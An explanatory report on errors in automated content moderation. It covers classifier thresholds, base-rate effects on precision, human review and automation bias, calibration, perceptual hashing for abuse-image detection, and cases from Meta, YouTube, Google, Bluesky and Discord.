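# False positives, unexplained decisions and weak appeals in automated content moderation

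## How an automated moderation decision is made

Content moderation means finding posts, images, messages and accounts that break an online platform's rules or the law, and removing or restricting them. Software does most of this work on the largest platforms. IT-Online reported that TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, of which automated systems found and took down 178 million. The software compares uploads with lists of known prohibited files, scores new material with machine-learning models and, increasingly, uses large language models to assess it. Human reviewers handle some of the remaining cases.

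Suppose that after a Halloween party, a student posts a photo of a forearm with stage make-up that looks like fresh cuts. The photo doesn't violate the platform's ban on promoting self-harm, but it must pass the same checks as every other post.

### Detection

A platform can flag a photo in several ways, and the simplest is to match it against known files. The software computes a perceptual hash, a short code that comes out similar for similar-looking images, and compares it with a hash database, a stored list of codes of prohibited images. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, describes a check of this kind for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when users upload files. TikTok takes its lists from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. A match identifies the file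 but not the reason somebody posted it.

The student's photo is new, so no list contains it, and it goes on to a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to break a given rule. Outsiders can follow this step unusually closely at Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels as a public stream and released the code of its labelling rules in 2024. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the process. Bluesky sends each image to Hive, a commercial service, which returns scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred visual concepts, including sexual activity, self-harm and heavy bleeding. A separate program then applies fixed rules to some of those scores and ignores the rest. In the 2024 code, which Bluesky may since have changed, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label. The researchers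 also examined 50 posts that carried a Bluesky label but that they had judged harmless, including body art that imitated self-harm.

Language models are a newer addition. TikTok says it is starting to use them, for instance to extract the factual claims from a video so that a moderator can check each one. Users can also report content, but a person may not review the report. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also uses software to settle user reports when the software can analyse the content. Human reviewers start with the cases that rank highest on severity, speed of spread and likelihood of violating a rule.

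### From score to penalty

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two separate systems. A model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and enforcement software then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a reviewer. The software acts only when the model's score is above a set threshold, which a company can change without changing the model.

In October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel and the start of the war in Gaza, violent footage surged on Meta's platforms. Meta responded by lowering the threshold at which its classifier removed violent and graphic posts from the region. According to *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, this made Meta less likely to miss posts that broke the rule but more likely to remove posts that did not. Meta had not restored the old thresholds by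 11 December.

Bluesky's settings are cautious about flagging images. Singh and colleagues found 36 harmful images that its automated system had missed, 22 of which had scored between 0.55 and the cutoff on a concept that the rules cover. A lower cutoff would have caught at least some of these, but it would presumably also have wrongly flagged more images of Halloween make-up.

Platforms can also send uncertain cases to human moderators. TikTok's software publishes a video if it finds no violation, removes it automatically given "a high degree of confidence", and passes the rest to moderators. The company reserves automatic removal for violations it considers clear-cut, such as nudity or threats to young people's safety. Bluesky's labelling times show a similar split between software and people. The median pornography label arrives 5.5 seconds after the post, while the label "rude", which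 human moderators apply, takes a median of 8.4 days.

If the student's photo scores 0.97, Bluesky by default puts a warning in front of it within seconds. Another platform might delete the photo or demote it, which means leaving it up but no longer recommending it to other users. TikTok can also suspend features such as direct messages, or record the violation as a strike, which counts towards heavier penalties and expires after 90 days. Enough strikes, or one severe violation, can lead to a permanent ban.

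Platforms respond more harshly to suspected child abuse images. Google removes the file and reports it to NCMEC, which forwards reports to the police. Google may then search the rest of the account and, depending on what it finds, issue a warning, cut off some services or disable the whole account. It commits to having a person review all newly identified material before it acts. It makes no such commitment for files that match its hash database, though it describes separate checks on the database's quality. TikTok also reports child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, and it alerts the police directly about specific, credible and imminent threats to life.

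### Notice, appeal and reinstatement

The student should now receive a notice. TikTok tells users in the app when it has removed something and gives the violation as the reason. Its moderators review appeals. In cases of child abuse material, Google allows two appeals and closes any that follow. Users can add more information in the second. When an appeal succeeds, the platform restores the post or account.

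In the Al-Shifa case, the process departed from its design. In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City, including dead and injured people, some of them children. Meta's automated systems removed it as violent and graphic content. The user appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal automatically, without human review, because its classifiers indicated high confidence that the post broke the rule. Those classifiers were the same kind of system that had removed the post. Meta examined the video again only after the Oversight Board took up the case. It could not establish that the video showed visible internal organs, which was what the rule prohibited, and it restored the post behind a warning screen.

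Meta restored the post with a warning screen but kept it out of recommendations. The Board accepted the warning screen but objected to the demotion. Reinstatement can therefore be partial, and a count of restored posts does not measure how many people saw them after they were restored.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta commits to having people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. It also promises that users can still appeal decisions about individual posts, but not that a person will decide those appeals.

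### Counting right and wrong decisions

Every decision about whether to flag content has one of four outcomes. In an invented example, a classifier checks 10,000 photos, 200 of which actually break the rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 true positives | 98 false positives | 258 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 false negatives | 9,702 true negatives | 9,742 |
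| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The student's photo is one of the 98 false positives. Four measures come out of the table:

- **Prevalence** is the share of all items that really break the rule: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- **Recall** is the share of real violations that the system flags: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of innocent items that the system flags: 98 of 9,800, or 1%.
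- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really break the rule: 160 of 258, or 62%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate. Both count innocent photos that were flagged, but the first divides that count by all innocent photos and the second by all flagged photos. The same system could flag 1% of innocent photos while 38% of the photos it flags are innocent.

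Real figures for precision and recall are scarce because outsiders can rarely see both what a platform flagged and what it let through. Outsiders can see both on Bluesky, where Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 labelled posts and judged 83.7% of them harmful, a precision of 0.837. They then drew 1,000 posts at random and found 27 harmful ones, a prevalence of 2.7%. Bluesky had labelled six of the 27, so recall was 0.222.

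The recall figure is based on very few posts, so it could easily be far off. The precision figure of 0.837 probably understates how reliable the typical label is. The researchers sampled nine kinds of label about equally, but pornography labels, which were all correct in the sample, outnumber all the others on Bluesky. Precision for "rude" was 0.509, but this reflects the difficulty of judging rudeness as much as Bluesky's labeling. The researchers often saw a reply without the conversation around it, and they disagreed among themselves about what counts as rude.

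### Three standards for a wrong decision

The table is based on the assumptions that someone knows which photos break the rule and that the rule is the right standard. A decision can be wrong under the platform's own rule, the law, or a fair rule, and these standards may give different answers.

On 22 March 2024 gunmen killed at least 143 people at a concert hall in Moscow. Three Facebook users posted footage or a still image of the shooting, with captions that condemned the attack or expressed concern for the victims. Meta's rule prohibits bystander footage that shows the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, whatever the caption. The company had already added one such video to a bank of prohibited footage. Its matching system removed two of the posts within minutes, and a human reviewer removed the third. All three users appealed, and human reviewers upheld every removal.

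The Oversight Board's *Footage of Moscow Terrorist Attack* (2024) agrees that all three posts clearly violated Meta's rule, but the Board overturned the removals. Its majority held that suppressing news of such public importance, with no clear risk of incitement, was inconsistent with the human rights responsibilities that Meta has accepted. It asked Meta to allow such footage behind a warning screen when people share it to report on or condemn an attack. A minority would have kept the posts down out of concern for the victims' dignity and their families, so the Board did not agree on what a fair rule would be. It seems clear that better software would not have helped, because the matching worked as Meta had configured it. All three removals would count as successes in an error rate computed against Meta's rule.

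A platform and the police can also reach different conclusions, even when the platform says it follows the law. In February 2021 Google disabled the account of a Californian father who had taken photos of his toddler's genitals for a medical consultation. The police investigated him and concluded that no crime had occurred, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. Google stood by the ban. In TechSpot's *Google refuses to reinstate account after it flagged medical images*, a company spokesperson said that Google follows US law in defining CSAM, and its head of child safety operations said that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. The police seem to have assessed the father's conduct, while Google's reviewers assessed the content of the photos.

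A moderation system can correctly flag a file and still wrongly implicate the person who uploaded it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he was still locked out of his accounts for months.

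### Why platforms automate

Companies automate moderation decisions to handle the volume of posts and to remove content quickly. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, even thousands of reviewers could not look at them all. In 2024, more than 96% of the content that TikTok's automated systems removed came down before anyone had viewed it, a speed that human reviewers could not match.

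Automation also spares reviewers from seeing some disturbing material. TikTok's moderators removed 60% fewer shocking and graphic videos over the course of 2024 as software took over more of them. It saves money too, though platforms publicize this motive less. *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, relayed a Financial Times report that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests and that the change could save the company billions of dollars a year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reported from the same story that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for some formats by the end of 2026.

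Meta also argues that its automated systems moderate better than people, reporting that the newer ones make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises accounts that employees gave the Guardian, who said that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, while wronged users find it harder than before to get help. Both accounts could be true. Average performance across many easy cases can improve while performance on hard cases gets worse, and the people who contact an employee for help mostly have hard cases.

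The strongest reason to tolerate some false positives is the harm a false negative can do. When a platform misses an abuse image, the image keeps circulating, and if the abuse is still going on, the police may lose their lead to the child. NCMEC escalated more than 51,000 reports in 2024 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger, according to the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*. Software first detects much of what reaches NCMEC. Brooks (2026), a Google vice-president, writes in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* that automated detection accounted for 99.57% of the content the company reported in the second half of 2025, and that 43 reports in Thailand, which Google had translated automatically, helped to identify 47 victims. These figures are a strong reason to keep the detectors running. The open questions are where to set their thresholds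 and what happens to people they wrongly flag.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content, and to let them contest the decision. Since 17 February 2024, the DSA has also required online intermediaries of every kind to report on their moderation at least once a year, including the error rates of their automated systems, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

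For the student with the painted arm, the process can fail at three points. The classifier can produce a false positive by flagging a photo that breaks no rule. The notice can leave the decision unexplained by citing a policy on self-harm without mentioning the make-up or anything else in the picture. The appeal can be too weak to correct the mistake because it relies on the same score that caused the removal, or on a reviewer who has no more information than the software had.

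## Why an accurate classifier can still flag many innocent people

In the example of the 10,000 photos, where 2% broke the rule, a false positive rate of 1% meant that 38% of the flagged photos were innocent. Many kinds of violation are much rarer on the largest platforms. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that adult nudity made up 0.07 to 0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content 0.20 to 0.21%. When violations are rarer, a larger share of flags falls on innocent people, even if the classifier stays the same.

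### The base-rate calculation

Precision depends on the recall r, the false positive rate f and the prevalence π. Out of N items, πN break the rule, and the classifier flags rπN of those. The other (1 − π)N items are innocent, and it flags f(1 − π)N of them. Dividing the true flags by all flags makes N cancel out:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose people post 1 billion items a day on a platform, and 0.05% of them, or 500,000, break a certain rule. A classifier that catches 90% of those correctly flags 450,000. If it also flags 0.1% of the innocent items, that adds 999,500 false flags, so only 31% of the flagged items break the rule (the classifier's precision). A company could still truthfully advertise that the classifier judges 99.9% of all items correctly, but that figure would mean little, because a program that never flagged anything would judge 99.95% correctly.

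With the same recall of 90%, other values of π and f give very different results:

| Prevalence | False positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 450,000 | 999,500 | 31% |
| 0.05% | 0.01% | 450,000 | 99,950 | 82% |
| 2.7% | 0.1% | 24,300,000 | 973,000 | 96% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 99,999 | 8% |

Singh and colleagues measured the 2.7% prevalence on Bluesky. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) explains that it is high partly because the annotators counted every kind of harm on Bluesky's own list, which includes pornography and rudeness. A precision figure for all rules together is therefore a poor guide to the precision for any one rule.

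The prevalence of 0.001% represents a very rare offence. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) raises this problem for software that looks for child abusers' accounts. The paper discusses a classifier for abusive accounts in general, which seem to make up about 5% of accounts before the platform acts. Accounts of child sexual abusers are probably orders of magnitude rarer, so a classifier for them needs better recall and a lower false positive rate to reach the same precision.

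The false positive rate usually matters most. In the case where precision is 31%, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only to 33%, while cutting false positives by 90% lifts it to 82%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. In Axelsson's example, a small installation produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from attacks. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, software that caught every attack could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 100,000 harmless entries.

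### What human review adds

Suppose the platform in the 31% case sends all 1,449,500 flagged items to human reviewers, who confirm 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. They remove 405,000 violations and 49,975 innocent items, so precision rises from 31% to 89%. Review helps this much because the reviewers are 18 times as likely to confirm a true flag as a false one. They also wrongly clear 45,000 violations, which lowers recall from 90% to 81%. Enforcing this single rule would require about 1.45 million reviews a day. At a minute each, that would occupy about 3,000 people for eight hours a day without a break.

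The gain shrinks if the reviewers defer to the software. If they confirm 98% of the true flags and 60% of the false ones, precision rises only to 42%. If they confirm every flag, it stays at 31%.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Moderators probably fall between these two groups. They know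 the rules and do the work for a living, but they have huge numbers of cases to get through, and agreeing with the software is often quickest.

Axelsson expected the opposite failure, in which an operator who sees mostly false alarms learns to ignore every alarm. In both cases, the reviewer's decision no longer depends much on the content.

Platforms can reduce the workload by reviewing only uncertain cases, as TikTok does. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) analyses this design as a choice of two thresholds, where humans review items that score between them. This works only if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this with six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items, simulating a system that sends reviewers the half each model is least confident about. For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model,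 the error rate on the remaining items fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo-2-7B was still wrong on 24.7% of the remaining items, and no reviewer would have seen those mistakes. Both are small, older models, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the two models. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to predict when the first is unreliable, and takes the costs of errors and reviews into account.

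*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) finds that fully automated moderation of tweets would either remove large amounts of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech, in every language studied. Many of the false positives were rude or aggressive tweets that didn't target a protected group. In a simulation, human reviewers started with the tweets that scored highest on predicted hatefulness and early engagement. Platforms' reported staffing was too low for high moderation rates, but hiring enough reviewers to prevent most engagement with hate would cost less than the maximum regulatory fines.

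### From posts to people

A low error rate per post can add up to a high chance of being wrongly flagged for someone who posts often. Somebody who posts ten comments a day writes 10,000 in less than three years. If all of them are innocent and the false positive rate is 0.01%, this person can expect one false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or 63%.

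A classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar material, so its errors usually aren't independent. The harmless posts that Bluesky had labelled included film stills, pop album covers and body art, and some people post little else. Hu's models also made nearly the same decisions when run again with different random seeds, so a second run would rarely correct a mistake. Two of the models flagged a sentence describing coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. Someone who often writes about being gay could presumably trigger such a model repeatedly. Errors can also cluster in time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

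Suppose 10,000 people each post 10,000 innocent items and receive one false flag each on average. If errors are independent, about 6,300 people get at least one flag, but only about 37 get five or more. Now suppose instead that all the errors fall on a tenth of these people, whose posts happen to resemble violations. Only 1,000 people get false flags, but they average ten each, and about 970 get five or more. If the platform bans accounts after five strikes, this clustering multiplies wrongful bans by more than 25, even though the average error rate is the same. Most users also never encounter the problem, so they may find it hard to believe the people who do.

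### Choosing the threshold

To set a threshold, a platform has to weigh false positives against missed violations. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard way of doing so. Let p be the probability that an item breaks the rule, C_FP the cost of acting against an innocent item, and C_FN the cost of leaving a violation alone. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper option when

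p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If they are equal, the platform should act whenever a violation is more likely than not.

A needless warning screen over a photo makes viewers click to see it, while a missing screen over a gory photo may upset them. If the platform considers a miss four times as bad, the threshold for adding a screen is a probability of 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, that the photo is gory. The platform should therefore cover many photos that are probably harmless. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

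People who are permanently banned can lose years of messages and family photos. If the platform considers a wrongful ban nine times as bad as a missed offender, the threshold is 0.9. For suspected child abuse it might reverse the ratio, because of what a missed offender can do to a child. The threshold then drops to 0.1, and about nine in ten people who score just above it are innocent. A wrongful ban does the same damage to its victim in both cases, but in the second the platform gives more weight to the possible victims of a missed offender. Any threshold implies a judgement about whose harm counts more, even if nobody at the company has written it down. A platform can reduce this conflict by using the low threshold only to send cases to a reviewer and requiring much more certainty for a ban.

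Even when a paper states which error it considers more serious, its error limits may not reflect that judgement. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) treats missed hate speech as the more serious error, so it aims to let through at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flag at most 10% of the others. Among a billion posts of which 0.05% are hateful, these limits would allow 25,000 misses and almost 100 million false flags, or about 4,000 false flags per miss, although the percentages may suggest that a miss counts only twice as much as a false flag.

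The best choice of model also depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common harmful items are. In Hu's comparison, OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items but flagged only 10% of harmless ones. It did best when the two errors counted equally and at most 5% of items were harmful. When a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, models that missed fewer harmful items did better.

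### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90%

The formula for weighing errors requires a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A classifier is calibrated if its scores are accurate probabilities, so that 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 break the rule. If Bluesky's self-harm cutoff of 0.96 were a calibrated probability, it would imply that the company considers a false label 24 times as bad as a missed photo. Outsiders can't infer Bluesky's priorities from the cutoff without knowing how well the scores are calibrated.

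All six of Hu's general-purpose models were overconfident. A simple correction, temperature scaling, converts the score to log-odds, divides it by a fixed number called the temperature, and converts it back. Engineers choose the temperature by checking the model's scores against items with known answers. The best temperatures for Hu's models ranged from 2.7, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.69, to 9.0, which turns it into 0.56. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It does not change the ranking of items, so the model gets no better at telling violations from innocent posts. But a platform that acts only on scores above 0.9 would act on fewer items.

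*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine models built specifically for moderation and found that they also tended to be overconfident, with significant miscalibration when people deliberately tried to trick them. The four moderation models in Hu's test were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose ones and raised fewer false alarms, though some missed a lot of harmful content.

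A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on its test set will overestimate the chance of a violation on a platform where violations are rarer. Elkan proves a formula for the corrected probability, which is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose half the items in the test set break the rule, as in Hu's benchmark. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that an item breaks the rule. On a platform where 0.05% of items break the rule, there are 1,999 innocent items for every violation, so the odds fall to 9 to 1,999. Fewer than one in 200 items with that score would break the rule.

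The formula assumes that only the mix of innocent and violating items changes. But test sets often contain harmless items chosen to be tricky, and everyday posts are probably easier to classify, so the real figure would be less extreme. Prevalence also changes over time. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% of views, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Platforms therefore have to keep checking their classifiers' calibration on recent content.

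### YouTube's greater reliance on automation in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either limit its software to what the remaining reviewers were able to check, which would leave more violations online, or let the software remove many videos without human review, knowing that some did not break its rules. It chose to remove more videos. Its reviewers normally cleared millions of automatically flagged videos every quarter. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube explicitly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in these areas more than tripled.

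YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, up from 6.1 million in the first, Tubefilter (2020) reported. Software first detected 95% of the removed videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter, and the share of successful appeals rose from 25% to 50%.

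The reinstated videos amount to 1.4% of removals, but the real error rate could be far higher because users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Still, the doubled success rate of appeals suggests that a larger share of removals were wrong than before. YouTube tried to limit the damage by not issuing strikes for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke a rule. Under the cost formula, this made each false positive less harmful, which gave YouTube more reason to accept a lower threshold.

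By September 2020, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. For a later quarter, Google's *Transparency Report* lists 9.5 million removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements, meaning 15% of appeals succeeded.

### Meta's higher thresholds since January 2025

Meta later moved in the opposite direction. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg (2025), announced that the company would restrict its automatic filters to illegal content and severe violations, wait for user reports before acting on lesser ones, and require much higher confidence before removing anything. He acknowledged that this "means we're going to catch less bad stuff".

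Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of items a day. Meta raised its thresholds, switched off the systems that made too many errors while it worked on them, and sometimes required several layers of review. It reports that mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

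Over the first quarter, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% of views, an increase of 200 to 300 views per million. Meta attributed this partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Bullying also rose slightly, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent content on Facebook increased again in the second quarter, and Meta attributed this to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes. It said it had since taken steps to counter the increase.

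After that, the effect of the thresholds is hard to isolate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes further increases largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples used for measurement. By mid-2026 the reported prevalence of violent content on Facebook was about three times its level at the end of 2024, but an unknown part of that increase came from the labelling changes and real-world events.

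The fall in mistakes is also less impressive than it sounds. The trade publication Social Media Today points out that a company that removes less content will make fewer mistakes, and that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20%. If removals and mistakes both halve, precision doesn't change. Meta had also relaxed some rules in January 2025. The digital-rights group SMEX argues that this affects what the company counts as hate speech, so stable prevalence doesn't mean that users still see the same amount of it.

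Even with higher thresholds, the number of innocent posts removed is large. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, but these mistakes made up about one in ten of its removals. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter.

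Better classifiers can reduce missed violations without such a large increase in false positives. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models that found violations its older systems had missed. Meta's precision across all rules on Facebook was still about 91%. However, it did not publish a separate figure for nudity, where any extra false positives would appear.

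## Detecting abuse images: matching known files and classifying new ones

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is among the rarest things platforms look for. Microsoft checked 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 of them, or 0.00027%, as CSAM, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers voluntary scanning of private messages and email in the EU. When violations are this rare, even a very good classifier would flag far more innocent photos than real cases. Platforms avoid this mainly by looking for files that somebody has already identified as CSAM.

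### How a perceptual hash works

An ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash can also find resized or lower-quality copies. PDQ, a method that Meta released in 2019 and one of several the Commission lists, works in five steps:

1. The software converts the photo to shades of grey and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. Fine detail disappears, but the arrangement of light and dark areas remains.
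2. A cosine transform describes this small picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and gives each pattern a number. PDQ keeps 256 numbers for the broad patterns.
3. Each number becomes a single bit, 1 if it is above the median of the 256 and 0 if it isn't. These bits are the code.
4. To compare two photos, the software counts the positions where their codes differ.
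5. If the count is at or below a cutoff, the photos match. Meta suggests a cutoff of 31 for PDQ.

Here is a toy version with 16 bits instead of 256:

| Image | Code | Bits that differ from the listed image |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 1011 0010 1110 0100 | – |
| Smaller copy of it | 1011 0110 1110 0000 | 2 |
| Unrelated photo | 0110 1011 0010 1100 | 8 |

With a cutoff of 2, the software matches the copy and ignores the unrelated photo. A cutoff of 4 would also catch more heavily altered copies, but it would wrongly match more unrelated photos. Every code in this example has eight 1s because the median splits the numbers in half. If all such codes were equally likely, an unrelated photo would match the listed image 0.5% of the time at a cutoff of 2 and 6.6% of the time at a cutoff of 4.

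Longer codes make accidental matches far less likely. If PDQ's codes were random in the same way, two unrelated photos would match less than once in 10^36 comparisons. NCMEC has shared more than nine million hashes with companies and partner organisations (Wilde, 2026, *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*). At that rate of accidental matches, a platform could compare a billion photos a day with all of these hashes for centuries without expecting a false match.

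False matches happen, so the codes of real images can't be random. A photo of people in a room contains many patterns of different strengths, and the bits of its code vary a lot from one such photo to the next. A chessboard, a spreadsheet or a nearly blank page has most of its contrast in a few regular patterns. The codes of these images fall within a small part of the possible range, so two images that look quite different to a person can have similar codes. PDQ therefore computes a quality score, which lets a platform discard the codes of images with too little detail.

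### Discord's wrongful bans over grids

In early July 2026, people complained that Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, had banned them for posting harmless images. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) lists grids, spreadsheets, chessboards and game images. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that one user said Discord had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and permanently suspended the account.

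Discord confirmed on X that it had wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts since May and about 200 more over the previous weekend. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* quotes the company's explanation, which describes two separate faults.

The matching software had matched harmless images to known harmful material. Discord acknowledged that similarity matching can produce false positives. Its system was supposed to pause the user's uploads while a staff member checked the image, so a false match should have caused only a short delay.

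According to Discord, a software bug made the system ban the account instead of pausing uploads, and then kept it from lifting the ban automatically after the review. Windows Central's reporter found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. If Discord's explanation is right, no reviewer made that decision, and reviewers may have cleared every one of these images while the bug kept the accounts banned.

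It isn't clear whether the false matches came from a conventional perceptual hash or from the detector Discord built on CLIP, an open-source model that learned to associate images with text. The Commission notes that this detector can find both known and new abuse images.

The weekend when complaints came to a head doesn't seem to have had unusually many bans. The bug had caused 8,200 bans by early July, or roughly 130 to 240 a day depending on when in May it appeared, compared with about 100 a day over the weekend. It had probably been causing bans at a similar or higher rate for weeks before Discord dealt with it. A routine search for banned accounts whose images reviewers had cleared should have found the bug much earlier, and Discord conceded that it should have caught the problem sooner. The company said it had unbanned everyone, although users disputed this in a community note under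 its post.

### When the list is wrong

Matching can also fail when the software works as intended, because someone has put a harmless image on the list. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police, showing three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of prohibited images, and its software was removing every copy it found.

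According to the Oversight Board's 2022 decision on the case, 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon, and 98% of the appeals succeeded. Meta's reviewers therefore decided about 210 times that the cartoon was allowed. Each decision restored only one post, and the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. The user who went to the Board was one of the few whose appeal had failed, because Meta had upheld that removal under a different rule.

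The Board told Meta to re-examine entries in its banks when many users appeal and most of them win, and to publish error rates for the banks. This seems an unusually easy way to reduce false positives, because a few successful appeals about one listed image are strong evidence that the entry is wrong, and deleting it prevents every future error it would cause. The same number of appeals would be only weak evidence about a classifier that handles millions of different images.

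Such errors are harder to find in lists of CSAM. Wilde points out that independent researchers can't inspect the databases behind tools like PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hashing software. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the organisations that maintain the lists and the companies that use them. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the Commission that their analysts check listed images or the quality of the hashes.

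### Judging images that nobody has seen before

To find new abuse images, a platform needs a classifier, which has a much harder task than the matching software. It has to estimate whether the person in the photo is under 18, which even a careful human can't always tell from a picture of a teenager. It also has to distinguish sexual images from innocent nudity, such as a toddler in the bath. The picture may not contain the context needed to do this, since a photo taken for a doctor can show the same thing as an abusive one.

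Prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia have tested classifiers on material already seized from suspects. Wilde reports false positive rates of 5 to 7%. The classifiers flagged babies in nappies and flowers, probably because such models learn any feature of the training images that happens to predict the label. These were research systems tuned to miss as little as possible, so a platform could get a considerably lower false positive rate by accepting more misses.

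The Commission cites a claim by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, that its classifier can reach 99% precision, and the Commission equates this with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both figures can be true only if roughly one in ten of the images is CSAM. If the share is 0.00027%, as in Microsoft's data, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 400 false flags for every correct one. The true share is probably higher, because Microsoft's figure excludes the images it missed, and Thorn's customers can set a stricter threshold to reduce false flags. Still, precision measured on a test set is close to useless for predicting precision on private photos.

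Wilde goes further and argues that the software's error rate on new material can't be established even in principle. Engineers can test the software on known material because those files have already been identified. But nobody can assemble a representative sample of new material, because it is by definition unidentified.

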